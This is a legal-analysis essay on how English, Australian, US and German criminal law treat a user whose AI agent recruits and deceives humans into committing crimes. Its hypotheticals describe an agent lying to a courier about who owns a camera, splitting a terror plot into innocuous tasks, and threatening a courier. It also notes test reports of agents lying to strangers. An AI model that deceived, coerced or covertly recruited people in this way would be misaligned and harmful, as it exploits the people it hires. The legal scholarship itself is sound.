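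The English approach also applies to accessories. Under *Johnson v Youden* (1950), someone who helps with an offence is liable only if they know its essential facts, though they need not realise that those facts amount to a crime. A court can infer this knowledge if the helper deliberately ignored the obvious.

The two approaches could produce different results for a courier who has strong doubts but says nothing. In England, the decision not to ask may itself be the evidence of knowledge. Under *Global-Tech*, the defence could argue that silence is not a deliberate action. That argument would be much harder to make if the courier had told the AI agent, "Don't tell me whose it is." *The AI Criminal Mastermind* says that a "don't ask questions" attitude might supply the fault element, but it could do so only for someone who had already seen a reason to ask.

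### Splitting a plan into harmless-looking tasks

An AI agent can divide a crime into tasks so that none of the people it hires sees a reason to be suspicious. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* gives a hypothetical example in which a user gets an AI agent to organise a terrorist attack, and the agent hires five people. One buys fertiliser, another buys a backpack, a third rents storage space, a fourth finds out where a major sporting event will take place, and a fifth buys tickets to it. Each task is lawful on its own, and a worker who does only one of them has no way of knowing about the attack.

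This protects the workers under most of the tests above. They don't know or suspect that a crime is involved, so they aren't avoiding confirmation of something they think highly probable. They would probably also count as innocent under an objective test, because the court would ask what a reasonable person would have suspected from what the worker knew, which was that someone had requested a backpack.

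*The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls these workers innocent agents, but the label is rather loose, because buying a backpack isn't part of the conduct element of murder. The buyer is an unwitting helper and isn't guilty as an accessory, because they don't know the essential facts.

In other cases, no single worker carries out the conduct element because the work is split up. In JURIST's surveillance example, each stranger records one fact about the same person's day. The English offence of harassment requires a course of conduct, which means conduct on at least two occasions when there is a single victim. A worker who notes one parked car on one evening has not engaged in a course of conduct, whatever they suspect.

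A physical theft is harder to divide up. An AI agent could pay one person to ask about the studio's opening hours and another to photograph its shelves, but someone must still carry the camera out, and that person sees the bag and meets the receptionist. The method also works less well if the AI agent keeps hiring the same reliable courier, who may begin to connect the tasks. It doesn't protect a worker whose only task is to hold a package with a gun in it.

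### People who said they had been tricked

Human organisers have long used unwitting people, and the best-known recent example is the murder of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. On 13 February 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, both said that men had hired them to play pranks for a video show and that they had thought this was another one. Four North Korean suspects left Malaysia the same day.

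Prosecutors rejected the prank story and charged the women with murder, which then carried a mandatory death sentence. In August 2018 the trial judge ruled that the evidence was strong enough to require both women to present a defence. In March 2019, after lobbying by the Indonesian government, prosecutors dropped the charge against Aisyah without explaining why. Three weeks later Huong pleaded guilty to causing hurt by dangerous means, which requires no intention to kill, and she was free by May.

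No court decided whether the women had been innocent agents, so the case is a weak legal precedent. It is more useful as evidence of what can happen to recruited people while the organisers are out of reach. Both women spent about two years in custody facing possible execution, though prosecutors never disproved their claim of innocence in court.

Drug couriers make the same claim far more often, and it can be true. The Australian Attorney-General's Department gives the example of an importer who uses an unwitting carrier; the importer's offence is complete when the carrier brings the drug into the country. But the defence is also easy to invent, as the US Supreme Court case *Diaz v. United States* (2024) illustrates. In August 2020, officers at the Mexican border found just over 54 pounds of methamphetamine, worth an estimated $368,550, hidden in Delilah Diaz's car. She said the car belonged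 to her boyfriend and she knew nothing about the drugs, although she did not know his phone number or where he lived.

The charge against Diaz required proof that she knowingly imported the drugs. A government agent testified as an expert that most couriers know what they are carrying. The agent explained that traffickers who used an unknowing driver could not be sure where the drugs would end up and would then have to retrieve them unnoticed. Diaz called a car specialist, who said that a driver could not have known the drugs were there. The jury convicted her, and she received 84 months in prison. Before sentencing, she admitted that she had made up the boyfriend and had smuggled drugs before.

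The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the agent's evidence was admissible because an opinion about most couriers is not an opinion about the defendant. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, objected that prosecutors could now call a witness to describe what "most" people in the defendant's position think and then urge the jury to conclude that the defendant thought the same.

The testifying agent's reasoning would be much less persuasive if an AI agent had hired the courier. A courier who thinks the job is ordinary will take the camera to the address given, and the platform can hold back payment until they prove delivery. Using an unknowing person therefore carries little of the risk described in the testimony. No one yet has data on what most people in that position know. Justice Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that defendants can use this kind of expert evidence too,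 so a courier's lawyer could call an expert to explain how convincingly AI agents have deceived people.

In some countries the courier may have to prove their ignorance. In *2019 SGCA 38*, a drug case against a Nigerian fan-belt trader, prosecutors relied on statutory presumptions about possession and knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal acquitted him, but under such presumptions an honest courier with no record of the messages could have serious difficulty proving their ignorance.

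### The courier with doubts

In variant C of the camera example, the courier has reason to suspect that the camera does not belong to the client. The bag's tag has a stranger's name on it, the fee is £400 instead of £40, and the AI agent has asked the courier not to tell the receptionist who sent them.

Only the tag bears directly on ownership, but it is weak evidence by itself, since people lend bags and buy them second-hand. The fee suggests the client is paying for more than transport, though an urgent job could explain part of it. The request for secrecy is the most damaging, because someone collecting their own camera has little reason to hide their name from the people looking after it. A jury would consider all of this together with whatever the courier wrote or said at the time.

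In a theft case, an English court first establishes what the courier actually believed, reasonable or not, and then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest. A courier who thought the job was odd but probably fine should be acquitted. If the courier had concluded that the camera was almost certainly a stranger's and kept quiet to get the £400, the court could realistically convict.

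It also matters when the recruited person realises the truth. A courier who notices the tag only once the camera is in the van took the camera innocently, but handing it over after that could be theft. Under section 3 of the Theft Act 1968, someone who has come by property innocently can still steal it by later dealing with it as if they owned it.

Money laundering is easier to prove because a suspicion that is more than fanciful is enough. But the prosecution must also show that the property came from a crime, so the courier's liability can depend on what the user intended. In variant A, where the user ordered the theft, the camera becomes stolen property when the courier takes it. A suspicious courier who then delivers it may be guilty, although the defence would argue that taking and delivery were a single act. In variant B, the user wanted no theft, so if the courier's doubts fall short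 of the fault element for theft, nobody has stolen the camera and there are no criminal proceeds to launder.

A courier can also be guilty of laundering but innocent of theft. The user in variant A could then still be the perpetrator of a theft through an innocent agent, even though the courier is convicted of laundering.

### When the client is an AI agent

The courier may also know that the client is an AI agent, and there is a reasonable argument that this should make them more suspicious. In the tests by OpenAI and the UK institute, AI agents lied to strangers to get their help, so a courier who has read about this has grounds to doubt an unverified statement about who owns a camera. Unlike an AI agent, a human client who lies also risks prosecution. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that courts may come to expect recruited persons to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents,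 and more care as the risks become better known.

However, a courier who knows that the client is software learns nothing from that about this particular camera. General distrust of AI is close to the vague unease that the Court of Appeal considered too little for suspicion. The shop workers whom Luna hired and the people who telephoned a library were doing lawful work, yet all of them would have been under suspicion from the start if having an AI client were itself a warning sign. Many workers also could not have known that their client was software, because RentAHuman's records described even postings from software as human.

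The second argument is stronger for offences that require actual knowledge or suspicion. Public awareness matters more under an objective test, because a court can assume that a reasonable person has heard that AI agents sometimes deceive people. Even then, the UK Supreme Court's test is whether that person would have been suspicious, given the information available to the defendant. The word "AI" in a client's profile adds little to that information.

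Whether the client is a human or an AI agent affects how a courier should check who owns the camera. A courier who asks a human client whether the camera is theirs, and gets a confident yes, has usually done enough to answer an accusation of wilful blindness. The same answer from an AI agent is less reassuring to a courier who knows it may be false, though asking is still evidence of good faith. The receptionist may be able to say whose camera it is. A courier who has serious doubts but asks only the AI agent, and avoids asking the receptionist because the truth might cost them £400, will find it hard to persuade a jury that they didn't know.

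## Convicting a user who intended the crime

In variant A, the user intends to steal the camera, but the courier is not a thief because he believed the AI agent's story about it. The user knows that the camera belongs to a photographer who rents space in the studio, and tells the AI agent to get hold of it by tonight without the photographer finding out. Without being told to, the AI agent uses a courier, makes up the false story and sets the £40 fee.

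*The AI Criminal Mastermind* calls the case of a criminal user "straightforward" and suggests convicting a user who does not carry out the final act as an accessory or for conspiracy. The user is guilty in most legal systems, but neither charge fits the camera case well. A conspiracy is an agreement between people to commit a crime, and the only other person here, the courier, agreed to an ordinary delivery. Convicting an accessory normally requires a guilty perpetrator, and the courier is not guilty. A prosecutor would do better to charge the user as the perpetrator of a theft through an innocent agent, a route the paper accepts when it discusses unwitting workers.

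### The Australian test, step by step

Section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code is the easiest of the rules to apply because it divides the question into parts. The federal theft offence covers only the property of federal bodies, so assume for now that the photographer works for a federal agency that owns the camera.

The user must have a fault element for each physical element of the offence ("physical elements" is the Code's name for the parts of the conduct element). The user wants the camera taken, knows whose it is, is dishonest and means to keep it. On the assumed facts this part is satisfied, though it may be hard to prove from a few typed instructions. The courier's thoughts and the contents of the AI agent's files are irrelevant here.

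The user must also have procured "conduct of another person". The Attorney-General's Department takes "procures" to mean intentionally causing the conduct or bringing it about. In its example, a passenger who keeps buying drinks for a driver aids and abets the driver's offence of drunk driving, while a passenger who secretly adds alcohol to the driver's glass procures it, because the driver doesn't know there is a decision to make. The Department also quotes the English criminal lawyer J. C. Smith, who says that procuring requires causation but no meeting of minds, while counselling and abetting require a meeting of minds but no causation. Aiding, on his view, requires actual help but neither causation nor a meeting of minds. The Department concedes that the Australian cases leave these distinctions unclear, but Smith's version fits a user and a courier who have never communicated.

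The other "person" has to be the courier, since software is not a person. The prosecution must therefore show that the user intentionally caused the courier to take the camera and used the AI agent to do so.

Finally, the conduct must be something that would have been an offence if the user had done it. A user who walked into the studio and carried off the agency's camera would commit theft, so this requirement is met. The requirement matters for offences that only people with a special status can commit.

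The choice of charge can make the case harder. Suppose the AI agent also emails the receptionist a forged note in which the photographer agrees to release the camera, and the prosecutor charges the user with obtaining property by deception. Section 11.3 allows a court to combine the procurer's own conduct with that of the other person. In the Department's example of the fraudulent order, A posts the order personally and leaves only the collection to the dupe. Here software wrote the email, so a court would have to treat the email as the user's own conduct, as if the user had sent it with a tool. It would also have to find that the user intended a deception. A theft charge avoids both problems because theft does not require deception, and the lies would serve only to explain why the courier went.

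### The American and English routes

If the camera belongs to a United States agency, section 2(b) of title 18 of the United States Code leads to the same result more simply. It is enough that the user wilfully caused the taking, so a court does not have to decide exactly how the AI agent and the courier relate to each other. If a delivery robot had collected the camera, section 2(b) would still apply but section 11.3 would not, and an Australian court would have to hold that the user had taken the camera personally by means of a machine.

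An English prosecutor has no statute and must argue from earlier cases, few of which concern conduct rather than deaths. Alldridge mentions *R v Butt* (1884), in which an employee gave his employer's bookkeeper false information and the bookkeeper innocently entered it in the books. The court convicted the employee, as principal, of falsifying the accounts. *Butt* resembles the camera example more closely than *Michael* does, because the offence was making an entry rather than causing a result.

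English law also offers an argument that doesn't depend on what the courier does. The Theft Act 1968 defines appropriation as any assumption of the rights of an owner. Telling a courier that the camera is the client's and should be brought to the client looks like such an assumption. If so, the theft was complete before the courier left home. But the AI agent told the courier this, so the argument works only if its message counts as the user's.

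The English route has a weakness that the Australian one lacks, since it requires the courier to be innocent. If the evidence leaves open whether the courier suspected something, the defence might argue that the prosecution has proved neither the courier's innocence nor the courier's guilt. That argument should fail, because the Court of Appeal held in *R v Giannetto* (1997) that a jury could convict a husband of murdering his wife without agreeing on whether he had killed her himself or had got someone else to do it. A jury that is sure the user set out to get the camera stolen could similarly convict without agreeing about the courier, because the user is guilty of theft as a perpetrator if the courier was innocent and as an accessory if not.

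### Why the courier's act does not break the chain

Each of these routes requires that the user caused the courier's conduct. Courts are usually reluctant to find that one adult caused another to act. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a person who supplies a class A drug is "never" guilty of manslaughter when "a fully-informed and responsible adult" injects it and dies. A later act by someone else breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed.

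The American scholar Sanford Kadish used the same idea to explain why the law needs the category of accessory. In *Accomplice Liability*, Capps (2020) illustrates Kadish's account with an example in which Alice pays Peter to take Violet's wallet while Alice distracts Violet. Peter's voluntary act is the final step between Alice's plan and the loss of the wallet, so Alice has not committed theft herself. She is guilty only because the law holds her responsible for Peter's theft.

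Capps doubts this view. He points out that when the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, nobody seriously replied that Truman was innocent because pilots had dropped the bombs. In *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability*, Moore lists the argument from intervening causes among the "bad reasons" for thinking that accomplices do not cause crimes. The dispute makes little difference to variant A. If Capps and Moore are right, even a user who hires a willing thief causes the theft, and a user who dupes an honest courier can hardly be in a better position. If Kadish is right, the prosecution must show that the courier's act was not free, deliberate and informed.

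Nobody threatened the courier, who acted freely and deliberately set out to collect a camera. The prosecution must therefore rely on what the courier did not know. The Court of Appeal's decision in *Benjamin Field and The King* (2026) has made it uncertain in England how much ignorance is enough.

Peter Farquhar died in October 2015, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. A jury convicted Benjamin Field of his murder in 2019. Field admitted making the whisky available, and Farquhar knew that he was drinking whisky. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, holding that Farquhar's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know that Field wanted him to die. In April 2026 a different panel of the court held that this had misapplied *Kennedy*. It reasoned that Field's secret intention did not change the act of drinking whisky, and that in law his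 position was not materially different from that of Kennedy, the drug supplier. The panel quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial. It also gave the prosecution permission to appeal to the Supreme Court, because its ruling conflicted with the 2021 decision.

An AI agent giving instructions will often leave out what an errand is for, so it matters whether the agent has hidden a fact or only a purpose. The courier in variant A is mistaken about a fact, believing that the camera is the client's when it is a stranger's. Ownership is part of the definition of theft, so the courier's act is not informed on either the 2021 or the 2026 reasoning. If the AI agent had instead said that the camera was a stranger's and concealed only the client's plan to sell it, the courier would have known everything that makes the taking a theft, and would still be a thief despite not knowing about the plan.

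### Software in the middle of the chain

The user deceived the courier only through an AI agent, which chose the courier, the story and the price. A defence lawyer could argue that these choices broke the chain of causation before the courier received any message.

Capps reaches the opposite conclusion in a second version of the wallet example. If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, Peter commits theft, because the drone does not act voluntarily. Teichmann (2026), in *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme*, reaches a similar conclusion for German law about attackers who use networks of hijacked computers. In Teichmann's view, an attacker who releases malicious code that then runs by itself still commits the offence directly. The lack of live control may affect what the attacker intended and which unplanned effects count against them, but it does not make the program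 a second participant. Teichmann takes the same view of attack programs that pick their own targets.

These examples do not quite settle the matter, because Peter's drone carries out an act that Peter chose, whereas the user in variant A chose only an outcome. One could also describe the AI agent's message as deliberate and informed, since its files contained both the truth about the camera and the lie. But a court that accepted this description would have to treat the user as at most an accessory to a theft that had no perpetrator.

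A free and informed act breaks the chain of causation because an adult who makes a choice should answer for it, and someone else should not have to. An AI agent cannot answer for anything in a criminal court, so treating its act as breaking the chain would defeat the purpose of the rule. Nobody would be responsible, and the one person who wanted the crime would go free. A formulation by Glanville Williams, which Alldridge quotes, supports this reading. It holds that a defendant who has done the last act they intended to do causes the result, even through an innocent agent, if there was "no subsequent criminal volition of another". An AI agent has no criminal volition, so under this test its act would not prevent the user from being the cause.

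The defendant also need not plan or direct every step. The politician John Stonehouse faked his disappearance in 1974 so that his wife, who knew nothing of the plan, would claim on his life insurance. The police found him before she made a claim, and he was guilty of attempting to obtain the money by deception. Alldridge observes that her claim would simply have been a foreseeable consequence of what he had done. A user who tells capable software to get hold of an object likewise sets off steps that are predictable in outline but not in detail.

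The case against the user in England thus rests on steps of very different strength:

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who intentionally gets an innocent human to carry out a crime is its perpetrator | Settled | *Michael* and earlier poisoning cases |
| The rule covers a taking as well as a death | Received view, with little direct authority | *Butt*; Alldridge disagrees |
| A person deceived about ownership does not break the chain | Follows from *Kennedy* | *Field* leaves other kinds of ignorance uncertain |
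| An AI agent's choices do not break the chain | Inference | Treatment of tools; no decision |
| The AI agent's false statements count as the user's own | Inference, and needed only for some charges | Treatment of tools; no decision |

### The German difficulty over who knows more

German law has different names for the two links. Section 25 of the Criminal Code distinguishes committing an offence oneself from committing it "through another", and Teichmann argues that "another" can only be a human being. A program cannot be mistaken or coerced, and it is not subject to the law's commands. He thinks extending the word to machines would create criminal liability by analogy, which the German constitution forbids. Someone who commits an offence using only software is therefore a direct perpetrator, and the software is a tool.

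A deceived human is different, however modern the means of deception. In Teichmann's example, an attacker tricks an employee into running a script that deletes data, and may commit that offence through the employee. By the same reasoning, the user in variant A steals through the courier, using the AI agent as a tool to reach him or her.

German law blames the person behind the scenes for controlling someone else through superior knowledge, and that reasoning is hard to apply here. Koch's doctor controls the nurse by knowing what is in the syringe. The user in variant A similarly knows that the camera belongs to someone else, but may not know what the courier believes. Only the AI agent's records show that anyone lied to the courier, and software cannot, in law, know anything.

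This would probably not help a user who expected the AI agent to fool somebody. German law treats a person as intending something if they recognise that it may happen and accept it. A user who says "get it however you like" may well have accepted that an honest person would be deceived.

A user is harder to convict if they expected the AI agent to hire a willing thief. Gründel (2026), in *Die mittelbare Täterschaft als Zurechnungsbegrenzung*, discusses a textbook case with the same structure. A customer asks a pharmacist for "the necessary things", meaning a sick friend's usual medicine. The pharmacist, who knows that the two friends have quarrelled, thinks the customer wants poison and supplies some that looks like the medicine. The customer gives it to the friend in good faith, and the friend dies. The pharmacist cannot be guilty of assisting an intentional killing, because the customer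 did not kill intentionally. Nor is the pharmacist guilty of killing through the customer, because the pharmacist did not know that the customer was unaware of the poison. The pharmacist may be liable for negligence, but not for the intentional killing they wanted to assist.

A user who thinks the courier is a thief makes the same mistake, believing they are instigating a theft when the courier has committed none. German law punishes attempted instigation only for more serious crimes, which do not include ordinary theft. The user would probably not escape liability entirely, because receiving and keeping the camera could still be misappropriation. The gap is still awkward, because a user who delegates the whole plan to an AI agent may not know whether it will find an honest helper or a thief. An English court should have less difficulty, because the user intended the camera to be taken and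 is guilty whether or not the person who takes it is honest.

Gründel's thesis offers a way around part of the problem. The prevailing German view attributes the intermediary's act to the person behind it, which Gründel thinks is unnecessary. Gründel starts with cases in which the victim is the intermediary. If A sets a bear trap and B steps into it, one might say that A injures B through B's own conduct. Nobody would say that if A shoots B and B's breathing shifts the wound by a few millimetres, although B's movement also contributed. In both cases A did something that caused the injury. Gründel proposes to judge all perpetrators by that causal contribution and to ask whether a later human act was independent enough to relieve them of responsibility. On this view, committing a crime "through another" is a special case of committing it oneself.

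For variant A, a court would then ask whether the user's order created the danger that someone would take the photographer's camera, and whether the courier's act was independent enough to relieve the user of responsibility. It would not need to find a person who knew more than the courier. This suits AI agents better than a theory based on one mind controlling another. The user's intention would still have to match what happened. Gründel's book is also a doctoral thesis that openly departs from the prevailing view, and its theory, like Alldridge's, is easier to apply to a killing than to a taking.

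### When the AI agent departs from the plan

So far the AI agent has done roughly what the user wanted. But it may do something that a user who intended a crime did not expect, and how this affects the user's liability depends on what was unexpected.

A user might claim not to have expected the AI agent to involve another human, thinking it would do everything online. This is hardly credible if the crime involves taking a camera from a building, because someone or something has to carry it out. English law allows a jury to find that a person intended a result they knew was virtually certain to follow from their actions.

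The claim is more plausible for crimes that look purely digital. Suppose a user orders an AI agent to empty a company's bank account and expects a technical break-in, but the AI agent persuades an honest bookkeeper to approve a transfer. Under section 11.3, the prosecution must prove that the user intentionally caused another person's conduct, and this user never had a person in mind. Section 2(b) requires only that the user wilfully caused the transfer. No English court has decided the point. The mother in *Michael* didn't plan for the boy to be involved either, but murder requires only that she caused the death. Pinkstone, who sent drugs by air, can't have known which airline staff would handle his box, but he did know that people would handle it.

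**Another method.** If the user expected the AI agent to trick the receptionist and it tricked the courier instead, the crime is the same. The fault element for theft concerns the property and its owner, not the trick used to take it. If the method involves a further offence, such as breaking a lock, convicting the user of that offence requires proof of fault for it as well.

**Another victim.** Suppose the photographer has locked the camera away, so the AI agent sends the courier for a similar one that belongs to another tenant. The poisoned-apple case of 1575 shows why it matters whether the law treats the AI agent as a tool or as something like an accomplice. A man named Archer advised Saunders to poison his wife, but the poison killed Saunders's child instead. Saunders was guilty of the child's murder although he had meant to kill only his wife. The judges held that Archer was not an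 accessory to that murder, because he had agreed to a different killing.

Treating the AI agent as the user's tool helps the prosecution here too, because it puts the user in Saunders's position, where intending to steal one stranger's camera is enough to convict for the theft of another's. If a court instead compared the AI agent to a human accomplice who had changed the target, the user would be in Archer's position and might escape conviction. The comparison with Saunders is imperfect, since an AI agent can choose a target and an apple cannot. A user who named one camera and forbade the AI agent to touch anything else would therefore have a better defence than one who asked for "a good camera from that studio". German writers have long disagreed about the liability of the person behind the scenes when the intermediary gets the wrong target, and Gründel devotes a section to the dispute.

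The crime that results may differ from the one the user intended. For example, a user wants a camera stolen quietly, and the AI agent tells a recruited person that the receptionist is holding the client's stolen camera and will not give it back. The recruited person pushes past the desk, grabs the camera and breaks the receptionist's wrist.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that if the AI agent commits a larger crime of the same kind as the one the user intended, the user is liable as an accessory so long as they foresaw the larger crime as a "possible" outcome of the joint enterprise. Its example is a person who knows that an accomplice has a knife and foresees that the accomplice may use it. It relies on *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985), a Privy Council decision on an appeal from Hong Kong, and *Badza* (2009), an English case that applied the same approach.

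That is no longer English law. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that *Chan Wing-siu* was wrong. Ameen Jogee was outside a house, shouting encouragement, when his companion stabbed a man to death in the hallway. The trial judge had told the jury that it could convict Jogee of murder if he realised that his companion might use the knife with intent to cause serious harm. The Supreme Court set the conviction aside. An accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight that the other person might commit it is only evidence from which a jury may infer that intention. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* states the requirement of intention correctly in its general account of accessories, so its later passage contradicts that account.

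*Jogee* was about two human offenders, and the user of an AI agent does not have a human accomplice in the same sense. It is better to compare the user's state of mind with the fault element of each possible charge. Causing grievous bodily harm with intent requires an intention to cause serious injury, which the user did not have, and foreseeing injury would not be enough. Inflicting grievous bodily harm, a lesser offence, can rest on awareness that some injury might result, so the user could be convicted of it if they knew that the AI agent might send someone to take the camera by force.

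The rule in *Chan Wing-siu* survives in a similar form in Australian common law. In *The Queen v Johns* (1980), a driver took a robber to a rendezvous and was to hide the proceeds in return for a share. The robbery ended in a killing, and the driver was guilty of murder because the killing was among the possibilities that the participants had contemplated. The High Court declined to follow *Jogee* in *Miller v The Queen* (2016). According to *The Osland ‘Wrong Turn’ and the Problems That Fictions Produce* (Dyer, 2019), academics have written a great deal about whether this extended form of joint criminal enterprise can be justified, but less about the basic doctrine, which has problems of its own. A simpler objection to applying the doctrine to a user and an AI agent is that a joint enterprise starts with an agreement between people, and the user has agreed nothing with the recruited person.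 To use the doctrine, an Australian court would have to pretend that the AI agent was a party to the plan.

Some American states go further. Capps describes laws that make an accomplice liable for any crime that is a "natural and probable consequence" of the one they joined in, if someone commits it to further the original crime. A few, including Arizona's, don't require that it be committed for that purpose. A prosecutor there could argue that a scuffle at the reception desk is a natural consequence of sending a stranger to remove someone else's camera. But these laws cover accomplices, and applying them to a user who dealt only with software would be new.

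Teichmann applies two tests to unplanned effects, neither of which requires an accomplice. The first is whether the result realised the particular danger that the defendant created, or came about in a quite untypical way. The second is whether the defendant intended the result. His examples are a flood of data that also disables third parties' computers and a worm that spreads faster than its author planned. If the defendant's intention did not cover the result, only offences of negligence remain. Damage that an AI agent does to the photographer's studio while getting the camera might pass both tests. But if the agent pays for the errand by stealing strangers' card details, the user may never have considered that crime, and is in much the same position with respect to it as a user who intended no crime.

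### A user who tries to stop the errand

The user's plans can change too. In variant A, the user might lose their nerve at five o'clock and type "forget it", but the AI agent has already booked the courier, who delivers the camera at six.

The closest authority is the High Court of Australia's decision in *White v Ridley (1978) 140 CLR 342*, as summarised by Student Law Notes. The court upheld a man's conviction for importing drugs even though he had tried, without success, to stop the airline from carrying them into the country. The airline was his innocent agent, and it completed the importation he had set in motion. The decision partly answers Alldridge's objection about timing, since the defendant was convicted even though he no longer wanted the crime when the airline completed it.

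Justice Gibbs accepted that a person could withdraw, but required them to countermand in time and do whatever they reasonably could to undo the effect of what they had done. Section 11.3 itself contains no rule about withdrawal.

By that standard, typing "forget it" would be enough if the message reached the AI agent before it had hired anyone and the user had good reason to think the agent would stop. Once a courier is on the way, the message alone is a weak defence. The user may have no way to contact the courier, but knows where the camera is and could telephone the studio. A user who doesn't warn the receptionist because that would reveal the plan has not done what they reasonably could to prevent the theft.

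## Crimes the doctrine does not reach, and helpers who know or refuse

Theft is a convenient charge against the user in variant A because anyone can commit it and, on the received view, can do so through another person. Some other offences can be committed only by certain people, or seem to require the perpetrator's own physical act. For these, an English court may be unable to treat the person behind an innocent agent as the perpetrator, even if that person planned everything.

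### Offences that only some people can commit

Suppose an unmarried user tells an AI agent to convince a man that his estranged wife is dead. The agent sends the man a forged death certificate, and he remarries. He has not committed bigamy, because he reasonably believes he is a widower, and neither has the user, because only a married person can commit bigamy.

The Attorney-General's Department regards offences by public officials as the more important example. If an outsider threatens a federal official into abusing their office, section 11.3 of the Australian Criminal Code lets a court attribute the official's conduct to the outsider. The outsider is still not guilty of abuse of public office, because being an official is part of the offence. A user who had an AI agent deceive the official would escape that charge for the same reason, though another charge, such as fraud, might fit.

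The problem can also arise the other way round. Hefendehl's lecture notes *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)* give the example of a German land registry official who gets an outsider to make a false entry. The outsider knows what is going on. Only an official can commit this offence, so the outsider is not the perpetrator, and the official has not made the entry. If neither were the perpetrator, officials could always escape liability by sending someone else. Many German writers therefore say that the official commits the offence through the outsider, and the influential theorist Claus Roxin holds that the official's duty alone is enough to make the official the perpetrator. On either view, it should not matter if the official used an AI agent to recruit the outsider.

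In England, the Law Commission's draft statute would have removed the restriction, so the unmarried user could have committed bigamy through the deceived husband.

### Offences that people must commit in person

A burglar must enter a building as a trespasser. Alldridge doubts that someone enters by sending in a child, a trained monkey or a robot. He relies on *Pratt v Martin* (1911), which concerned a game statute that required the defendant to enter the land himself. The court held that a man who sent his dog onto another person's land had not done so. Two leading textbooks on theft took the opposite view to Alldridge's. If the AI agent in variant A gave the courier the code to the photographer's locked room, the user could be guilty of theft, but a burglary charge would be open to argument.

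Kadish calls such offences "nonproxyable" and thinks the limit is merely technical. He sees no moral reason to spare someone who brings about an act through a person who does not understand it, when someone who encourages a guilty perpetrator to do the same act is liable. Alldridge replies that a court should not convict people of one thing because they did something else that was equally bad. People are entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and an indictment should describe what the defendant did. Kadish's point is a good reason for Parliament to change a statute, but not for judges to stretch it during a trial.

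### *Cogan and Leak*

Both difficulties arose in *Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), a Court of Appeal case usually called *Cogan and Leak*. According to *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, a Quimbee case brief, Leak came home from drinking with Cogan and told his wife that she was going to let Cogan have sex with her. Leak watched while Cogan had sex with her, and she sobbed throughout. Cogan said he had believed that she consented. The jury thought that any such belief was unreasonable and convicted Cogan of rape and Leak of aiding and abetting it.

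The House of Lords then decided in *Morgan* that a genuine belief in consent was a defence even if unreasonable, so the Court of Appeal quashed Cogan's conviction. (The defence would fail today, because the Sexual Offences Act 2003 requires the belief to be reasonable.) But the court upheld Leak's conviction. Leak's wife had not consented, he knew that, and he had procured the act, so Cogan's state of mind was irrelevant to Leak's guilt.

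The judges added that the prosecution could have charged Leak as the perpetrator, since he had used Cogan's body as his instrument. At that time, however, the law presumed that a wife consented to sex with her husband, so a man could not in law rape a wife he lived with. The judges thought the presumption did not extend to a husband who got a friend to have sex with his wife.

Alldridge would convict Leak as an accessory, as the jury did, but objects to calling him the perpetrator for two reasons. First, prosecutors would have had to allege in the indictment that Leak himself had intercourse with his wife without her consent, although the charge concerned what Cogan did. Second, if Leak had done it himself, it would not have been a crime.

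The Australian Code rules out the judges' additional reasoning because it requires that the conduct "would have constituted an offence on the part of the procurer". A husband immune from conviction would not have committed an offence, so a court could not convict him of rape by treating Cogan's act as his. The Attorney-General's Department concludes that section 11.3 implicitly rejects the decision, and notes that the difficulty largely disappears if a statute defines the offence as causing penetration without consent. England now has a separate offence of causing someone to engage in sexual activity without their consent, so a prosecutor would no longer need innocent agency to charge a user whose AI agent deceived one person about another's consent.

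### Procuring only the conduct

Leak's actual conviction points to a more general alternative, which is to convict the person who got someone else to act as an accessory who procured the conduct element. A court can do this even if the person who acted is not guilty and there is no perpetrator. In the bigamy example, the husband married while his wife was alive, and the unmarried user could be guilty of procuring that conduct because an accessory does not need to be married.

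The usual authority is *R v Millward* (1994). According to LawTeacher's *R v Millward*, an employer told a worker to drive a tractor whose tow-hitch was in poor condition. The trailer came loose, hit a car and killed a passenger. The jury acquitted the driver of causing death by reckless driving but convicted the employer of procuring the offence. The employer argued that recklessness was part of the conduct element, so the driver's acquittal meant there was nothing to procure. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the conduct element was taking the defective vehicle onto the road and thereby causing the death, which had happened regardless of what the driver knew.

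This route fails if the conduct element is missing. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus conductor gave a driver careless directions, and the driver followed them with reasonable care. The court acquitted the conductor of aiding and abetting careless driving because the conduct element was driving without due care, and nobody had done that. In a later case with a similar result, a farmer, Edward Muntz, employed Thomas Marchant to drive a machine with forward-pointing spikes on the front, and a fatal accident followed. The Court of Appeal quashed Marchant's conviction for causing death by dangerous driving and Muntz's for procuring it. As LCCSA's note *R v (1) Thomas John Marchant (2) Edward Muntz* (2003) explains, the machine was in its original condition and authorised for road use, so its state did not make the driving dangerous in law.

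The same gap could arise if an AI agent gave a careful van driver bad directions. A user who wanted the van to hit someone could still be guilty of murder or causing injury with intent, because neither crime requires anyone to drive carelessly. In the camera example, the conduct element of theft is present, so a prosecutor could fall back on *Millward* if a court refused to treat the courier's taking as the user's own.

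The same approach covers a helper who knows what they are doing but has a defence. In *R v Bourne* (1952), a husband forced his wife to commit a sexual offence. The court upheld his conviction for aiding and abetting it, although she would have had a defence of duress. An AI agent might similarly threaten to publish a courier's private photographs. A courier who gave in would probably be guilty too, because English law accepts duress only in response to a threat of death or serious injury.

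### A helper who knows

A courier who knows that the camera belongs to a stranger and takes it for the client to keep is a thief. The AI agent's false story does not change this, because the courier did not believe it. In that case, the user in variant A is an accessory.

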